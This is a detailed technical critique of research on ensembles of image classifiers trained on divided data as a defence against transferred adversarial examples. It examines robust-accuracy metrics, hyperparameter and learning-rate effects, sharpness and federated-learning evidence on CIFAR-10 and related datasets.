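Andreina and colleagues call the loss of clean accuracy minimal, but it is minimal only with three nodes. With seven nodes, clean accuracy is 0.81, against 0.94 for the full-data ensemble, so errors on unaltered pictures rise from 6% to 19%. Even the small loss with three nodes depends on an oddly weak baseline, because the full-data ensemble of three reached only 0.88. In later tests by Zimmer and Karame, three full-data models trained with default settings reached 0.95, almost the same as five. Against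 a three-model baseline of 0.94, the loss in the earlier experiment would have been 7 points.

Andreina and colleagues also recommend a "near-optimal" combination of 87% clean accuracy and 71% robust accuracy. They found it by plotting all their separately trained ensembles, including those with varied architectures, optimisers and schedulers, and keeping those that no other ensemble matched or beat on both measures (the Pareto frontier). None of the averages they list for 3, 5 or 7 nodes reaches this combination, and those with 87% clean accuracy have only 60% to 62% robust accuracy. The recommended combination therefore probably comes from a single favourable run, and anyone repeating the procedure should expect a worse result.

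### Unchanged labels and correct labels

These figures also depend on Andreina and colleagues' formula, which counts a wrong label as robust if the attack leaves it unchanged. This favours the nodes, because they mislabel more unaltered pictures than the full-data ensemble does.

The published numbers limit the size of the effect. Out of 100 pictures, seven nodes label 81 correctly and 19 wrongly before the attack, and the attack leaves 74 labels unchanged. The number of pictures that keep the correct label is therefore between 55, if all 19 wrong labels are among the unchanged ones, and 74, if none are. In general, with clean accuracy c and reported robust accuracy m, where m is no larger than c, the share of pictures that keep the correct label lies between m − (1 − c) and m.

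| Number of models | Full-data ensemble, reported | Full-data ensemble, still correct | Tuned nodes, reported | Tuned nodes, still correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.31 | 0.19 to 0.31 | 0.60 | 0.47 to 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.35 | 0.29 to 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.54 to 0.70 |
| 7 | 0.37 | 0.31 to 0.37 | 0.74 | 0.55 to 0.74 |

The true values are probably near the lower ends, because the attack is designed to make the correct label less likely and so often reinforces a wrong label that the model already prefers. At the lower ends, the nodes' advantage is 28 points with three models, 25 with five and 24 with seven. The stricter count reduces this advantage, but the nodes still lead by 16 to 19 points in the least favourable case, which combines the lowest value for the nodes with the highest for the full-data ensemble.

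The stricter count matters more when choosing how many nodes to use. Going from five nodes to seven raises the reported robust accuracy by 4 points, but under the stricter count the lower end rises by only 1 point, from 0.54 to 0.55. Clean accuracy falls by 3 points. Much of the apparent gain from the last two nodes may therefore be wrong labels that the attack did not change.

### Ways of combining the outputs

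Andreina and colleagues compared averaging with two kinds of voting. In hard voting, each node votes for its most likely label and the label with the most votes wins. In weighted voting, each vote counts in proportion to the node's confidence.

In the earlier example with nodes A, B and C, the attack made A give "dog" a probability of 0.85, while B and C still gave "cat" probabilities of 0.65 and 0.55. Averaging the probabilities gave "dog". Hard voting would give "cat" by two votes to one, and weighted voting would do the same by 1.20 to 0.85. Voting can therefore produce the right label even when one node gives a wrong label a high probability.

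In the experiment, however, voting did not help. These results are for nodes that also used different optimisers.

| Method | Clean accuracy (3, 5, 7 nodes) | Mean robust accuracy (3, 5, 7 nodes) |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 0.86, 0.83, 0.80 | 0.64, 0.70, 0.76 |
| Hard voting | 0.83, 0.82, 0.78 | 0.62, 0.69, 0.75 |
| Weighted voting | 0.85, 0.83, 0.79 | 0.63, 0.70, 0.76 |

Averaging did as well as or slightly better than the other two methods everywhere, but the differences in robust accuracy were at most 2 points, with confidence intervals of 3 to 5 points either way. Ties may explain why hard voting did worst with three nodes. If three nodes predict three different labels, the vote is tied, while averaging still uses each node's second-ranked label. An operator could choose any of the three methods without much effect on robustness, at least against an attacker who builds the pictures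 without knowing which method the service uses.

### The regression

To estimate how much each feature of the defence contributes, Andreina and colleagues fitted a linear regression to their results. This method expresses robust accuracy as a sum, with one term for each feature, and chooses the coefficients that make the squared errors as small as possible. For averaged outputs and nodes with a common architecture, optimiser and scheduler, the CIFAR-10 formula is:

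robust accuracy ≈ 0.2058 + 0.0288 × N + 0.3453 × T

N is the number of models. T is 1 for independently tuned nodes and 0 for the full-data ensemble. With seven tuned nodes, the formula gives

0.2058 + 0.0288 × 7 + 0.3453 = 0.753

The measured value is 0.74. Across all the results, the regression accounts for 87.4% of the variation in robust accuracy. Of the other terms, hard voting lowers the prediction by 0.012 and weighted voting by 0.005, while those for varying the architecture, optimiser and scheduler are each below 0.01 in size.

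The coefficient for tuning, 0.3453, is by far the largest. Its 95% confidence interval is 0.326 to 0.364, which is probably too narrow because the calculation treats every result as independent. All the experiments started from the same five configurations, and the results for the three voting methods probably came from the same trained models.

The formula also gives an extra model the same effect in both kinds of ensemble. In the measurements, going from three models to seven added 14 points for the tuned nodes but only 6 for the full-data ensemble. The formula therefore overestimates the full-data ensemble of seven, at 0.407 against a measured 0.37, and underestimates the gain from additional nodes. A second regression, on tuned nodes alone, gives a gain of 0.0354 per node. Neither formula works far beyond seven nodes. With 20 tuned nodes, the first predicts a robust accuracy of 113%.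 Andreina and colleagues acknowledge that the gains must level off at some point.

Each extra node adds another output to the average but leaves every node with fewer training pictures. The coefficient for N combines these two effects for the tuned nodes, whereas each member of a full-data ensemble trains on all 50,000 pictures, whatever the ensemble's size.

### Tuning and divided data

Andreina and colleagues interpret the coefficient of 0.3453 as the effect of using diverse hyperparameters. But every ensemble of tuned nodes also had divided data, and every baseline ensemble had neither feature. With seven models, the experiment filled only two of the four possible combinations:

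| | Trained with public code | Tuned by each node |
|---|---|---|
| All the data for every model | 0.37 | Not tested |
| Separate data for each model | Not tested | 0.74 |

A regression can't show how much of the difference comes from tuning and how much from data when the two always occur together. A contribution of 0.30 from the data and 0.05 from tuning would fit the results as well as the reverse. The tests with varied architectures, optimisers and schedulers don't separate the two effects either, because the nodes in those tests also had separate data and tuned their own hyperparameters.

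The published version is inconsistent about whether the baseline had all the data. Andreina and colleagues first write that they divided the training data in every scenario they considered. Later they write that each member of the baseline ensemble had the complete dataset, which is how they explain why its clean accuracy does not fall as members are added. The results support the later statement. With seven members, the baseline reached a clean accuracy of 0.94, which is hard to believe if each model saw only 7,100 pictures. In later experiments by Zimmer and Karame, seven models trained on separate data at default settings reached only 0.86.

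The nodes' models may have been trained less thoroughly, as well as on different pictures. At the same batch size, 200 epochs on 7,100 pictures involve about one seventh as many weight updates as 200 epochs on 50,000.

Even the part of the effect that comes from tuning may not come from diversity. The three starting configurations that use a form of SGD have learning rates between 0.006 and 0.033, well below the usual default of 0.1, and the weight decay in all five configurations is below the default of 0.0005. Zimmer and Karame later found that lowering either value makes a model more resistant to transfer attacks, even if all the nodes use the same value. If tuning lowered these values on every node, it could have made the nodes more robust without making them more different from each other. To check this, an experimenter could tune the settings once, give them to every node, and compare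 the result with nodes that tune separately.

### FashionMNIST

The main result did not hold on the second dataset, FashionMNIST. Andreina and colleagues publish only the regression for this dataset, in which the coefficient for tuning is 0.0026, or about a quarter of a percentage point. Its p-value is 0.471, so if tuning and divided data had no effect, an estimate at least this far from zero would occur in about 47% of such experiments. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.005 to 0.010, so any benefit in this set-up is at most about one point.

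The constant in this regression is 0.9403, compared with 0.2058 for CIFAR-10. The formula gives 0.9403 + 0.0030 × 3 = 0.949 for a full-data ensemble of three models. The attacks changed only about 5% of the labels even without the defence, so the defence could help very little. A limit of 8/255 may be too small for these pictures.

The FashionMNIST result therefore does not support the defence, but it is only weak evidence against it. Andreina and colleagues write that most of their findings are consistent across the two datasets. This is true of the small effects of varying the architecture, optimiser or scheduler, but not of the large effect of tuning and divided data, which they found only on CIFAR-10. A test with a larger ε would show whether the defence helps on FashionMNIST when the attack is strong enough to do damage.

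### Gradient similarity

Andreina and colleagues explain the robustness in two steps. They first propose that changing the training choices makes two models' gradients differ by more than some amount γ, summed over a set of pictures. The second step is the linear calculation set out earlier, in which an attack transfers less well when the gradients are less similar. They give no value for γ, and they argue for the first step by listing the factors they expect to influence training, so the explanation depends on measurements.

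They computed the cosine similarity between the gradients of the nodes' models and those of the surrogates, and averaged it over the test images. The three values they report are for nodes that differed in architecture, optimiser and scheduler as well as in data and hyperparameters.

| Nodes | Gradient similarity | Mean robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.028 | 0.66 |
| 5 | 0.029 | 0.67 |
| 7 | 0.020 | 0.73 |

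If lower similarity causes higher robustness, the two columns should move in opposite directions. They do between five and seven nodes, but between three and five both rise slightly. There are no confidence intervals, so both the rise in similarity from 0.028 to 0.029 and the fall to 0.020 could be noise. Even a perfect inverse order across three values would occur by chance one time in six. There is also no similarity value for the full-data ensemble, so these values can't explain why the nodes did so much better than the baseline.

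The differences are also too small to explain the change in robustness in a simple way. In the earlier example, where the correct label started with a probability of 0.90, a similarity of 0.028 would lower that probability to 0.875, and a similarity of 0.020 to 0.882. An attack this weak would change hardly any labels, but the real attacks changed between 27% and 34% of them. The gradients may agree well on a minority of pictures despite the low average, and the average applies only to the start of an attack that takes many steps.

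The full version of the paper also has a chart of similarities for all the scenarios. Andreina and colleagues see no clear pattern in it for the different kinds of variety, but they do see a noticeable decline as the number of nodes grows. The number of models can't directly explain this decline, because the chart compares individual models with the surrogates, and a model's gradients don't depend on how many other models are in the ensemble. But going from three nodes to seven shrinks each node's share of the data from 16,700 pictures to 7,100, which may also change its tuned settings. If the decline is real, the smaller share of data is the most likely cause.

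## Separating the effect of divided data from that of hyperparameters

In the first experiment, each node had its own data and its own hyperparameters. Zimmer and Karame gave every node the same hyperparameters, so no gain can come from differences in settings between nodes. They found that dividing the data makes an ensemble much harder to attack at the usual settings. Lowering the learning rate does the same, even for a single model trained on all the data. But most of the advantage of divided data disappears among ensembles with the same clean accuracy.

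### One setting at a time

Zimmer and Karame trained ResNet18 models on CIFAR-10 with SGD, lowering the learning rate along a cosine curve. They trained for up to 200 epochs, stopping early if results on a held-out 20% of the data stopped improving.

They kept three of the four hyperparameters at their default values and varied the fourth. They tried 15 learning rates from 0.0001 to 0.4, 18 weight decays from 0.000001 to 0.01, six values of momentum from 0.8 to 0.99 and seven batch sizes from 32 to 2,048. They did this for a central model and for full-data ensembles, i.i.d. nodes and non-i.i.d. nodes in groups of three, five and seven. Each result is an average over three runs.

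Zimmer and Karame ran the transfer attack on 1,000 randomly chosen test pictures, using the ten surrogates with default settings described earlier.

The paper gives no confidence intervals, but the default settings appear in all four tables, which gives some idea of the noise. Robust accuracy for five i.i.d. nodes is 0.45, 0.38, 0.39 and 0.48. The values for three nodes vary by only 2 percentage points and those for seven nodes by 3. A difference of less than about 10 points between two single results may therefore mean little, at least in the middle of the range.

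### Divided data at the default settings

The table shows clean accuracy followed by robust accuracy at the default learning rate of 0.1.

| Number of models | Full-data ensemble | I.i.d. nodes | Non-i.i.d. nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.95, 0.00 | 0.92, 0.07 | 0.90, 0.21 |
| 5 | 0.96, 0.00 | 0.89, 0.45 | 0.88, 0.47 |
| 7 | 0.96, 0.00 | 0.86, 0.63 | 0.84, 0.65 |

The attack changed nearly every label predicted by the full-data ensembles, whatever their size, but left 63% of labels unchanged with seven i.i.d. nodes. Nodes therefore don't need different hyperparameters to resist this attack, and the large coefficient for tuning in the earlier regression could be due mostly to the divided data.

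The gain depends heavily on the number of nodes. Zimmer and Karame report an average robust accuracy of 42% for divided data at the default learning rate, but the results range from 7% to 65%. With three i.i.d. nodes there may be no useful gain, because if the formula counts unchanged wrong labels as robust, the 7% could consist entirely of pictures that the ensemble had already mislabelled. With seven nodes, at least 49% of the pictures must keep their correct label.

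Adding members to the full-data ensemble had no effect at this learning rate, so much of the increase seen when going from three nodes to seven probably comes from each node training on a smaller share of the data.

The full-data baseline is also much weaker here than in the first experiment, where the same attack left a robust accuracy of 0.31 to 0.39. The two experiments used different target architectures and probably different surrogates, so gains over the two baselines are not directly comparable.

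### Different mixes of classes

To make a non-i.i.d. split, both studies draw each node's share of a class from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces random proportions that add up to 1. A smaller value of the parameter α makes the split more uneven, and both studies use α = 0.9. For three nodes, a node's share of a class then has a mean of 33% and a standard deviation of about 25 percentage points. Of the 5,000 training pictures of cats, one node could easily receive 2,900 and another 400.

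Andreina and colleagues found that splitting the data unevenly had almost no effect on robustness when the nodes tuned their own hyperparameters. For three, five and seven nodes, mean robust accuracy was 0.61, 0.69 and 0.75 with the uneven split and 0.60, 0.70 and 0.74 with the even one. Clean accuracy was 1 to 3 points lower with the uneven split. In their regression, the estimated effect of the uneven split on robustness was 0.4 points (95% confidence interval −4.3 to 5.1), so a modest effect in either direction remains possible.

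Zimmer and Karame found a larger difference with three nodes. The uneven split raised robust accuracy from 0.07 to 0.21 at a learning rate of 0.1, and raised it from 0.30 to 0.42 at 0.01. The largest gap between the two splits in their learning-rate results is 14 points, although they describe improvements of up to 21%. With five or seven nodes, the splits differed little except at learning rates above the default.

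However, the uneven split also lowers clean accuracy, and it has no advantage when clean accuracy is equal. At a clean accuracy of 0.89, three i.i.d. nodes have a robust accuracy of 0.49 and three non-i.i.d. nodes have 0.21. At 0.87, seven i.i.d. nodes have 0.57 and seven non-i.i.d. nodes have 0.29. Models trained on different distributions may well have less similar gradients, as Zhang and colleagues suggested, but in these experiments an operator could get at least as much robustness from an even split by choosing a different learning rate.

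### How hyperparameters affect sharpness

Zimmer and Karame explain the effect of hyperparameters in terms of sharpness, the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of the loss's second derivatives with respect to the weights. Near a sharp solution, a small change in the weights can raise the loss steeply.

A loss with one weight θ shows why the learning rate matters. Suppose the loss is ½aθ², so that a is its curvature and its lowest point is at θ = 0. The gradient is aθ, and one step of gradient descent without momentum or weight decay gives

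new θ = θ − ηaθ = (1 − ηa) · θ

The steps approach the lowest point only if 1 − ηa is between −1 and 1, which requires a < 2/η. In a sharper valley, each step overshoots by more than the previous one, and the weight moves further from the lowest point. Training can settle only where the curvature is below 20 when η = 0.1, but the limit rises to 20,000 when η = 0.0001, so much sharper solutions become possible.

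Neural networks have millions of weights and a more complicated loss, but Zimmer and Karame cite earlier work in which the sharpness of the final solution was also roughly inversely proportional to the learning rate. That work used the whole training set for each step, but the relation also held approximately for small batches.

The other settings work in related ways:

- **Batch size.** A gradient computed from few pictures is noisy, and the noise helps push the weights out of narrow valleys. This helps explain why a lower ratio η/B leads to sharper solutions, and it means that a larger batch should have a similar effect to a lower learning rate.
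- **Momentum.** If the gradient stays the same for many steps, the momentum rule eventually moves the weights by η/(1 − μ) times that gradient. The multiplier on η is 10 at μ = 0.9 and 5 at μ = 0.8, so lowering momentum roughly halves the effective learning rate in this case.
- **Weight decay.** Earlier work linked the product ηλ to an implicit penalty on the network's first derivatives. Lowering λ weakens this penalty and allows a less smooth model.

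Lower values of η, μ and λ and a higher B should therefore make a model sharper. Zimmer and Karame predict that a sharper model is harder to attack through surrogates trained at the defaults. As discussed earlier, the doubtful part of this argument is the step from sharpness in the weights to the gradients of the input, so the measurements matter more than the prediction.

### Results for the four hyperparameters

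The learning rate had the largest and most consistent effect. Each cell gives clean accuracy followed by robust accuracy, and the nodes have i.i.d. data.

| Learning rate | Central model | Seven full-data models | Three nodes | Seven nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.93, 0.00 | 0.95, 0.00 | 0.92, 0.02 | 0.89, 0.17 |
| 0.1 (default) | 0.95, 0.00 | 0.96, 0.00 | 0.92, 0.07 | 0.86, 0.63 |
| 0.01 | 0.93, 0.01 | 0.95, 0.00 | 0.90, 0.30 | 0.85, 0.67 |
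| 0.004 | 0.92, 0.05 | 0.94, 0.03 | 0.89, 0.49 | 0.81, 0.70 |
| 0.001 | 0.89, 0.31 | 0.92, 0.28 | 0.83, 0.66 | 0.74, 0.67 |
| 0.0001 | 0.83, 0.48 | 0.87, 0.52 | 0.75, 0.62 | 0.65, 0.61 |

One central model with a learning rate of 0.0001 reaches a robust accuracy of 0.48 without divided data or an ensemble, but loses 12 points of clean accuracy. Seven full-data models at the same learning rate are only slightly more robust, at 0.52, but have a clean accuracy of 0.87. Averaging several models therefore helps mainly by recovering some of the lost clean accuracy.

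The headline improvement of 64% comes from three i.i.d. nodes, whose robust accuracy rises from 0.02 at a learning rate of 0.4 to 0.66 at 0.001. The gain over the default learning rate is 59 points. Seven nodes already reach most of their robustness at the default, and lowering the learning rate below about 0.002 reduces both measures.

Larger batches also improved robustness. For seven full-data models, raising the batch size from 128 to 2,048 increased robust accuracy from 0.00 to 0.27 and lowered clean accuracy by only 3 points. For three i.i.d. nodes, doubling the batch size to 256 increased robust accuracy from 0.05 to 0.44 and lowered clean accuracy by one point. A batch size of 2,048 increased their robust accuracy to 0.66 but lowered clean accuracy to 0.79.

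The results agree with the η/B rule when the ratio is raised, but not when it is lowered. Raising η to 0.4 and cutting B to 32 both multiply the ratio by four, and they give similar results for seven i.i.d. nodes: a clean accuracy of 0.89 and a robust accuracy of 0.17 with the higher learning rate, and 0.90 and 0.11 with the smaller batch. A batch size of 2,048 divides the ratio by 16, as would a learning rate of about 0.006. But three nodes at learning rates of 0.004 and 0.008 have robust accuracies of 0.49 and 0.38, well below the 0.66 they have with the large batch, and their clean accuracy is about 10 points higher. The large batch must therefore have some effect beyond changing the ratio. It gives a node with about 13,000 training images only six or seven weight updates per epoch, which may be too few.

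Lowering weight decay from the default to 0.0001 raised the robust accuracy of three i.i.d. nodes from 0.06 to 0.53 and reduced clean accuracy by 3 points. The effect on a central model was erratic, with robust accuracy of 0.27, 0.41 and 0.18 at three neighbouring weight decay values between 0.000002 and 0.000008, so the single best value isn't a safe recommendation.

Lowering momentum from 0.9 to 0.8 helped only where the data were divided. Results rose from 0.07 to 0.24 with three i.i.d. nodes and from 0.38 to 0.52 with five, but stayed at 0.00 for the full-data ensembles.

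### ImageNet and a second architecture

On ImageNet, Zimmer and Karame varied only the learning rate and trained for 90 epochs. Lowering the rate from 0.1 to 0.002 raised robust accuracy from 0.11 to 0.21, while clean accuracy fell from 0.69 to 0.56. Lowering it further to 0.001 reduced clean accuracy to 0.47 and robust accuracy to 0.20.

The effect has the same direction as on CIFAR-10, but the trade is poor, since the operator loses 13 points of clean accuracy to gain 10 points of robustness. Even that gain is uncertain if a wrong label that stays the same under attack counts as robust, because the share of wrong labels also grew by 13 points. The paper reports no ImageNet results for divided data, so its central claim about separate nodes has no support on that dataset.

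The learning rate had a similar effect on a second architecture, the compact MobileNetV2, tested on CIFAR-10 with five non-i.i.d. nodes. Lowering it from 0.1 to 0.004 raised robust accuracy from 0.12 to 0.64 and reduced clean accuracy from 0.88 to 0.79.

The effect of divided data varies more between architectures. At the default learning rate, five non-i.i.d. ResNet18 nodes had the same clean accuracy of 0.88 but a robust accuracy of 0.47, almost four times as high. Dividing the data while keeping the default settings can therefore give a lot of protection with one architecture and very little with another.

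### Comparison at equal clean accuracy

Comparing every arrangement at the same learning rate favours divided data, because nodes trained on divided data make more errors on unaltered pictures. An operator usually needs a certain clean accuracy and wants the most robust ensemble that achieves it. Zimmer and Karame do not compare divided and undivided data at equal clean accuracy, but readers can do so by matching entries in their tables. Matching also removes most of the problem with counting wrong labels, since both ensembles have the same number of them before an attack.

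The table gives robust accuracy, with the learning rate that produced it in brackets. The nodes have i.i.d. data.

| Clean accuracy | Seven full-data models | Three nodes | Five nodes | Seven nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.87 | 0.52 (0.0001) | No result | 0.59 (0.008) | 0.57 (0.04) |
| 0.89 | 0.48 (0.0004) | 0.49 (0.004) | 0.39 to 0.48 (0.02 to 0.1) | 0.17 (0.4) |
| 0.92 | 0.28 (0.001) | 0.02 to 0.12 (0.04 to 0.4) | Not reached | Not reached |

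At 0.89, three nodes are no more robust than the full-data ensemble, and seven nodes are far less robust. At 0.87, five and seven nodes score 7 and 5 points higher than the full-data ensemble, which is within the variation between repeated measurements. At 0.92, the full-data ensemble is clearly better. This table contains no gap like the 63-point one between seven nodes and the full-data ensemble at the default learning rate.

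These results are for the learning rate alone, and divided data does somewhat better when the other hyperparameters are included. I compared the best i.i.d. result with the best full-data result across all four tables. The nodes have higher robustness at clean accuracies of 0.87 (0.61 against 0.52), 0.89 (0.54 against 0.51) and 0.91 (0.44 against 0.32), but lower robustness at 0.92 (0.15 against 0.28) and 0.93 (0.01 against 0.27). The lead at 0.91 comes from a single result, for three nodes with a batch size of 256. Picking the best of many noisy results also exaggerates robustness, especially where there are more results to pick from.

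The full-data ensembles keep a clean accuracy of 0.87 even at the lowest learning rate, so their robustness at lower clean accuracies, such as 0.80, is unknown. The nodes reach their highest robust accuracy, 0.66 to 0.70, at clean accuracies below 0.87. A single central model with a clean accuracy of 0.83 has a robust accuracy of 0.48, against 0.66 for three nodes. This suggests that divided data may help an operator who can accept many errors on clean inputs, but the gap may partly reflect the use of three models instead of one.

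An operator who holds all the data would therefore gain little by dividing it. But several organisations that hold their own data and cannot share it are unable to build a full-data ensemble. They have to train on divided data anyway, and they get some robustness as a side effect.

### Evidence from federated learning

*Towards Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Federated Learning* (Li, Gao and Wang, 2024) made the comparison at equal clean accuracy by design. The study divided CIFAR-10 evenly among 100 clients, as nodes are usually called in federated learning, and merged the updates from 10 of them in each round. This produces a single model, so the study gives evidence about dividing data but not about combining the outputs of separate models.

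Li and colleagues trained both the federated model and a central one until each reached 90% clean accuracy (75% for a small network and 55% on ImageNet200, a larger dataset). They then built adversarial examples with ten steps of projected gradient descent. Among pictures that both models label correctly before alteration and that fool the surrogate afterwards, their transfer rate is the share that also fool the target.

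| Surrogate and target | ResNet50, CIFAR-10 | Small network, CIFAR-10 | ResNet50, ImageNet200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central to central | 91.5% | 68.2% | 83.1% |
| Central to federated | 71.9% | 56.6% | 54.0% |
| Federated to central | 97.7% | 71.8% | 86.7% |
| Federated to federated | 99.8% | 76.3% | 95.6% |

Training on divided data lowered the transfer rate from a central surrogate by 12 to 29 percentage points, although the central and federated targets had the same clean accuracy. This is better evidence for an effect of divided data than the CIFAR-10 ensembles provide. But equal accuracy does not make the models equal in other respects. Without early stopping, the central ResNet50 reached 95.2% and the federated one 92.3%, so stopping both at 90% left the central model further from its best accuracy.

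The protection depended on the surrogate being trained differently from the target. Adversarial examples made with a federated surrogate fooled the federated ResNet50 almost every time. The attacker also did not need to know how the data had been divided. In a separate test, surrogates trained on a different random division worked about as well as those trained on the real one (p = 0.393 for the difference).

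Training a surrogate on more data did not always make its attacks transfer better. Li and colleagues considered an attacker who controls some of the clients, lets them behave normally during training and then uses their images to train a surrogate centrally. A ResNet50 surrogate trained on data from 20 clients had a transfer rate of about 90%, compared with 71.9% when trained on all the data. They suggest that a surrogate with little data is too inaccurate to resemble the target, while one with plenty of data differs from the target mainly in how it was trained. With a stronger attack, data from 10 clients were enough for a transfer rate of 85%.

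No one has repeated this test on a separately trained ensemble. But each of five nodes holds 20% of the data, the same share as those 20 clients together, so one node's data might be enough to train an effective surrogate.

Li and colleagues also varied how the data was divided among clients. Transfer from a central surrogate fell as the number of clients grew and when each client held fewer classes. The Dirichlet parameter had a clear effect on ResNet50 but no significant effect on the small network (p = 0.76). They tested much more uneven splits than α = 0.9, including clients with only two classes. This may explain why they saw an effect of class mix and Andreina and colleagues did not.

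Averaging more clients in each round lowered the transfer rate too. That result says little about separately trained nodes, which never merge their weights.

### Diversity or weaker models

Dividing the training data among nodes could protect an ensemble in two ways. The nodes might make different mistakes, which averaging corrects. Or each node's model might resist the attack on its own, because a model trained on few images has little in common with a surrogate trained on all of them. Only the first explanation requires the nodes to differ from each other.

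A formula from Li and colleagues makes the distinction precise. They intended it for federated averaging, but it describes the average output of n independently trained models, so it fits a separately trained ensemble better. For an altered picture x′ with correct answer y, the expected squared error is

E‖y − f_n(x′)‖² = E‖y − f̄(x′)‖² + (1/n) · E‖f̄(x′) − f(x′)‖²

Here f is one trained model, f_n is the average of n such models, and f̄ is the average over all the training sets they might have received. The first term on the right is the error that the models share, and the second is the variation between them. Suppose the shared error is 0.30 and the variation is 0.35. One model then has an expected error of 0.65, and the average of seven has an expected error of 0.35. Adding more models can remove the variation but not the shared error.

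The formula holds each model's share of the data fixed, but in the experiments the share shrinks as nodes are added, which changes both terms. Zimmer and Karame credit both the greater variety among the nodes and their sharper solutions, but they give no robust accuracy for a single node's model. With a fifth of the data held out, each of seven nodes trains on about 5,700 images. If one such model already had a robust accuracy near 0.63, variety among the seven would contribute almost nothing to the ensemble's robustness.

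Their results do show that separate data are not sufficient for robustness. Seven i.i.d. nodes have a robust accuracy of about 0.63 at the default settings, but it drops to 0.17 with a learning rate of 0.4, to 0.14 with a weight decay of 0.002 and to 0.11 with a batch size of 32. In all three cases the data are still separate, and clean accuracy rises from about 0.86 to 0.89 or 0.90. The default settings suit a model trained on all 40,000 remaining pictures. They evidently left these nodes, with 5,700 each, less accurate than they could have been, and training the nodes better removed most of their robustness.

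This supports the view that the nodes are robust because their training is incomplete, but having fewer pictures must matter for some reason besides reducing the number of weight updates. At the default batch size, each of seven nodes makes about 45 updates per epoch. A full-data ensemble with a batch size of 1,024 makes about 39, yet its robust accuracy is 0.11, compared with 0.66 for the seven nodes in the same table.

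Low clean accuracy alone doesn't explain the robustness either. Five i.i.d. nodes have a clean accuracy of 0.87 with either a learning rate of 0.008 or a momentum of 0.99, but their robust accuracy is 0.59 with the former and 0.07 with the latter. Similarly, a central model has a clean accuracy of 0.84 with either a learning rate of 0.0002 or a momentum of 0.99, but its robust accuracy is 0.49 with the former and 0.04 with the latter. Models that lose accuracy because of small training steps are much more robust than those that lose it because of large or unstable steps. This fits the sharpness explanation better than a general rule that less accurate models are more robust.

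The most plausible explanation is that small shares of data and small steps both produce models with unusual input gradients, so attacks built on ordinary surrogates work poorly against them. It is less clear whether such models are under-trained or overfitted. Training accuracy would help settle this, since an under-trained model does badly even on its training pictures, but Zimmer and Karame don't report it. They report that training took 186 epochs on average at the default settings and 41 at the settings they recommend, and they attribute the difference to faster convergence followed by earlier overfitting.

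Differences in hyperparameters, which were the first study's explanation for its results, also look unnecessary. The table compares that study's independently tuned nodes with nodes that all used a learning rate of 0.004. Both rows of robust accuracy are for the full Common Weakness attack.

| | Three nodes | Five nodes | Seven nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy, independently tuned | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
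| Clean accuracy, common settings | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Robust accuracy, independently tuned | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| Robust accuracy, common settings | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.70 |

With five and seven nodes, ensembles trained with one common learning rate have the same clean accuracy as those trained with diverse hyperparameters, and their robustness is within 3 points. With three nodes, robustness differs by 10 points, but clean accuracy differs too. The studies used different target architectures and probably different surrogates, so the close match may be partly luck. Still, it suggests that diverse hyperparameters contribute little to robustness.

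The comparison also raises a doubt about tuning as a defence, because a more successful search for accuracy might have led Andreina and colleagues' nodes to settings at which the robustness largely disappears. Those nodes tuned for accuracy alone, yet seven of them reached only 0.81, while Zimmer and Karame got 0.89 or 0.90 from seven nodes by changing a single default. Andreina and colleagues searched learning rates only up to 0.1, though they also used different architectures from Zimmer and Karame.

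### The missing experiment

To test whether varying the hyperparameters between nodes helps, an experimenter would have to keep the data and the average settings the same. For example, five nodes could keep the same i.i.d. shares in two versions of the experiment. In one version, they would use learning rates of 0.002, 0.004, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04. In the other, all five would use 0.009, roughly the geometric mean of those rates.

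Existing results suggest roughly what to expect if the differences add nothing. When all five nodes share one of those learning rates, robust accuracy is 0.68, 0.66, 0.57, 0.48 or 0.39, depending on the rate. The average is 0.56, and clean accuracy averages 0.86. A mixed ensemble that scored about the same as these averages would be no better than its parts. A robust accuracy of 0.70 at the same clean accuracy would be good evidence for diverse hyperparameters. The four measurements at the default settings vary enough that the experimenter would need many more than three runs to detect a gain of 5 points.

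A similar test would isolate the effect of separate data. Five models could all train on the same 10,000 pictures from different random starting weights, and five others on separate sets of 10,000. Every model would then have the same amount of data and the same number of updates, so a higher robust accuracy for the second group would have to come from the differences between their pictures. Testing each model alone would also show how much of the protection comes from combining them. If the first group did just as well, the operator could get the same protection by training every model on one small share of the data and discarding the rest.

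## Comparison with varying the architecture, optimiser or scheduler

A more familiar way to make ensemble members differ is to give them different architectures. Andreina and colleagues did this with nodes that already had separate data, and robustness barely changed. But studies that craft adversarial examples on one model and use them to attack another find that the examples transfer much less well between different architectures. Both results can be right, because ensemble members can differ from each other without differing, on average, from the attacker's surrogate models.

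### Results for the nodes

Andreina and colleagues tested seven kinds of variation added to separate data, using the random draws described earlier. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then mean robust accuracy over the three attacks, on CIFAR-10.

| What varies besides data and hyperparameters | Three nodes | Five nodes | Seven nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.87, 0.60 | 0.84, 0.70 | 0.81, 0.74 |
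| Architecture | 0.85, 0.66 | 0.84, 0.72 | 0.82, 0.76 |
| Optimiser | 0.86, 0.64 | 0.83, 0.70 | 0.80, 0.76 |
| Scheduler | 0.87, 0.60 | 0.84, 0.71 | 0.81, 0.74 |
| Architecture and optimiser | 0.87, 0.62 | 0.84, 0.69 | 0.79, 0.77 |
| Architecture and scheduler | 0.85, 0.65 | 0.85, 0.71 | 0.82, 0.74 |
| Optimiser and scheduler | 0.86, 0.62 | 0.85, 0.70 | 0.80, 0.75 |
| All three | 0.85, 0.66 | 0.85, 0.67 | 0.82, 0.73 |

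Varying only the architecture raises robust accuracy by 6, 2 and 2 points with three, five and seven nodes. A dependable effect should also appear when the optimiser or scheduler varies too. With three nodes, the four rows with varied architectures average 3 points more than the other four, but with five or seven nodes the averages are almost the same. Varying all three settings at once is no better than varying the architecture alone, and with five nodes it is 5 points worse.

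The gain with three nodes also comes with a 2-point loss of clean accuracy. An operator could make much the same trade by adding nodes. Going from three to five tuned nodes lowers clean accuracy from 0.87 to 0.84 and raises robust accuracy from 0.60 to 0.70. Linear interpolation between those points gives a robust accuracy of 0.67 at a clean accuracy of 0.85, compared with 0.66 for the three nodes with different architectures at the same clean accuracy.

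The regression on all the CIFAR-10 results gives these estimates, in percentage points of robust accuracy:

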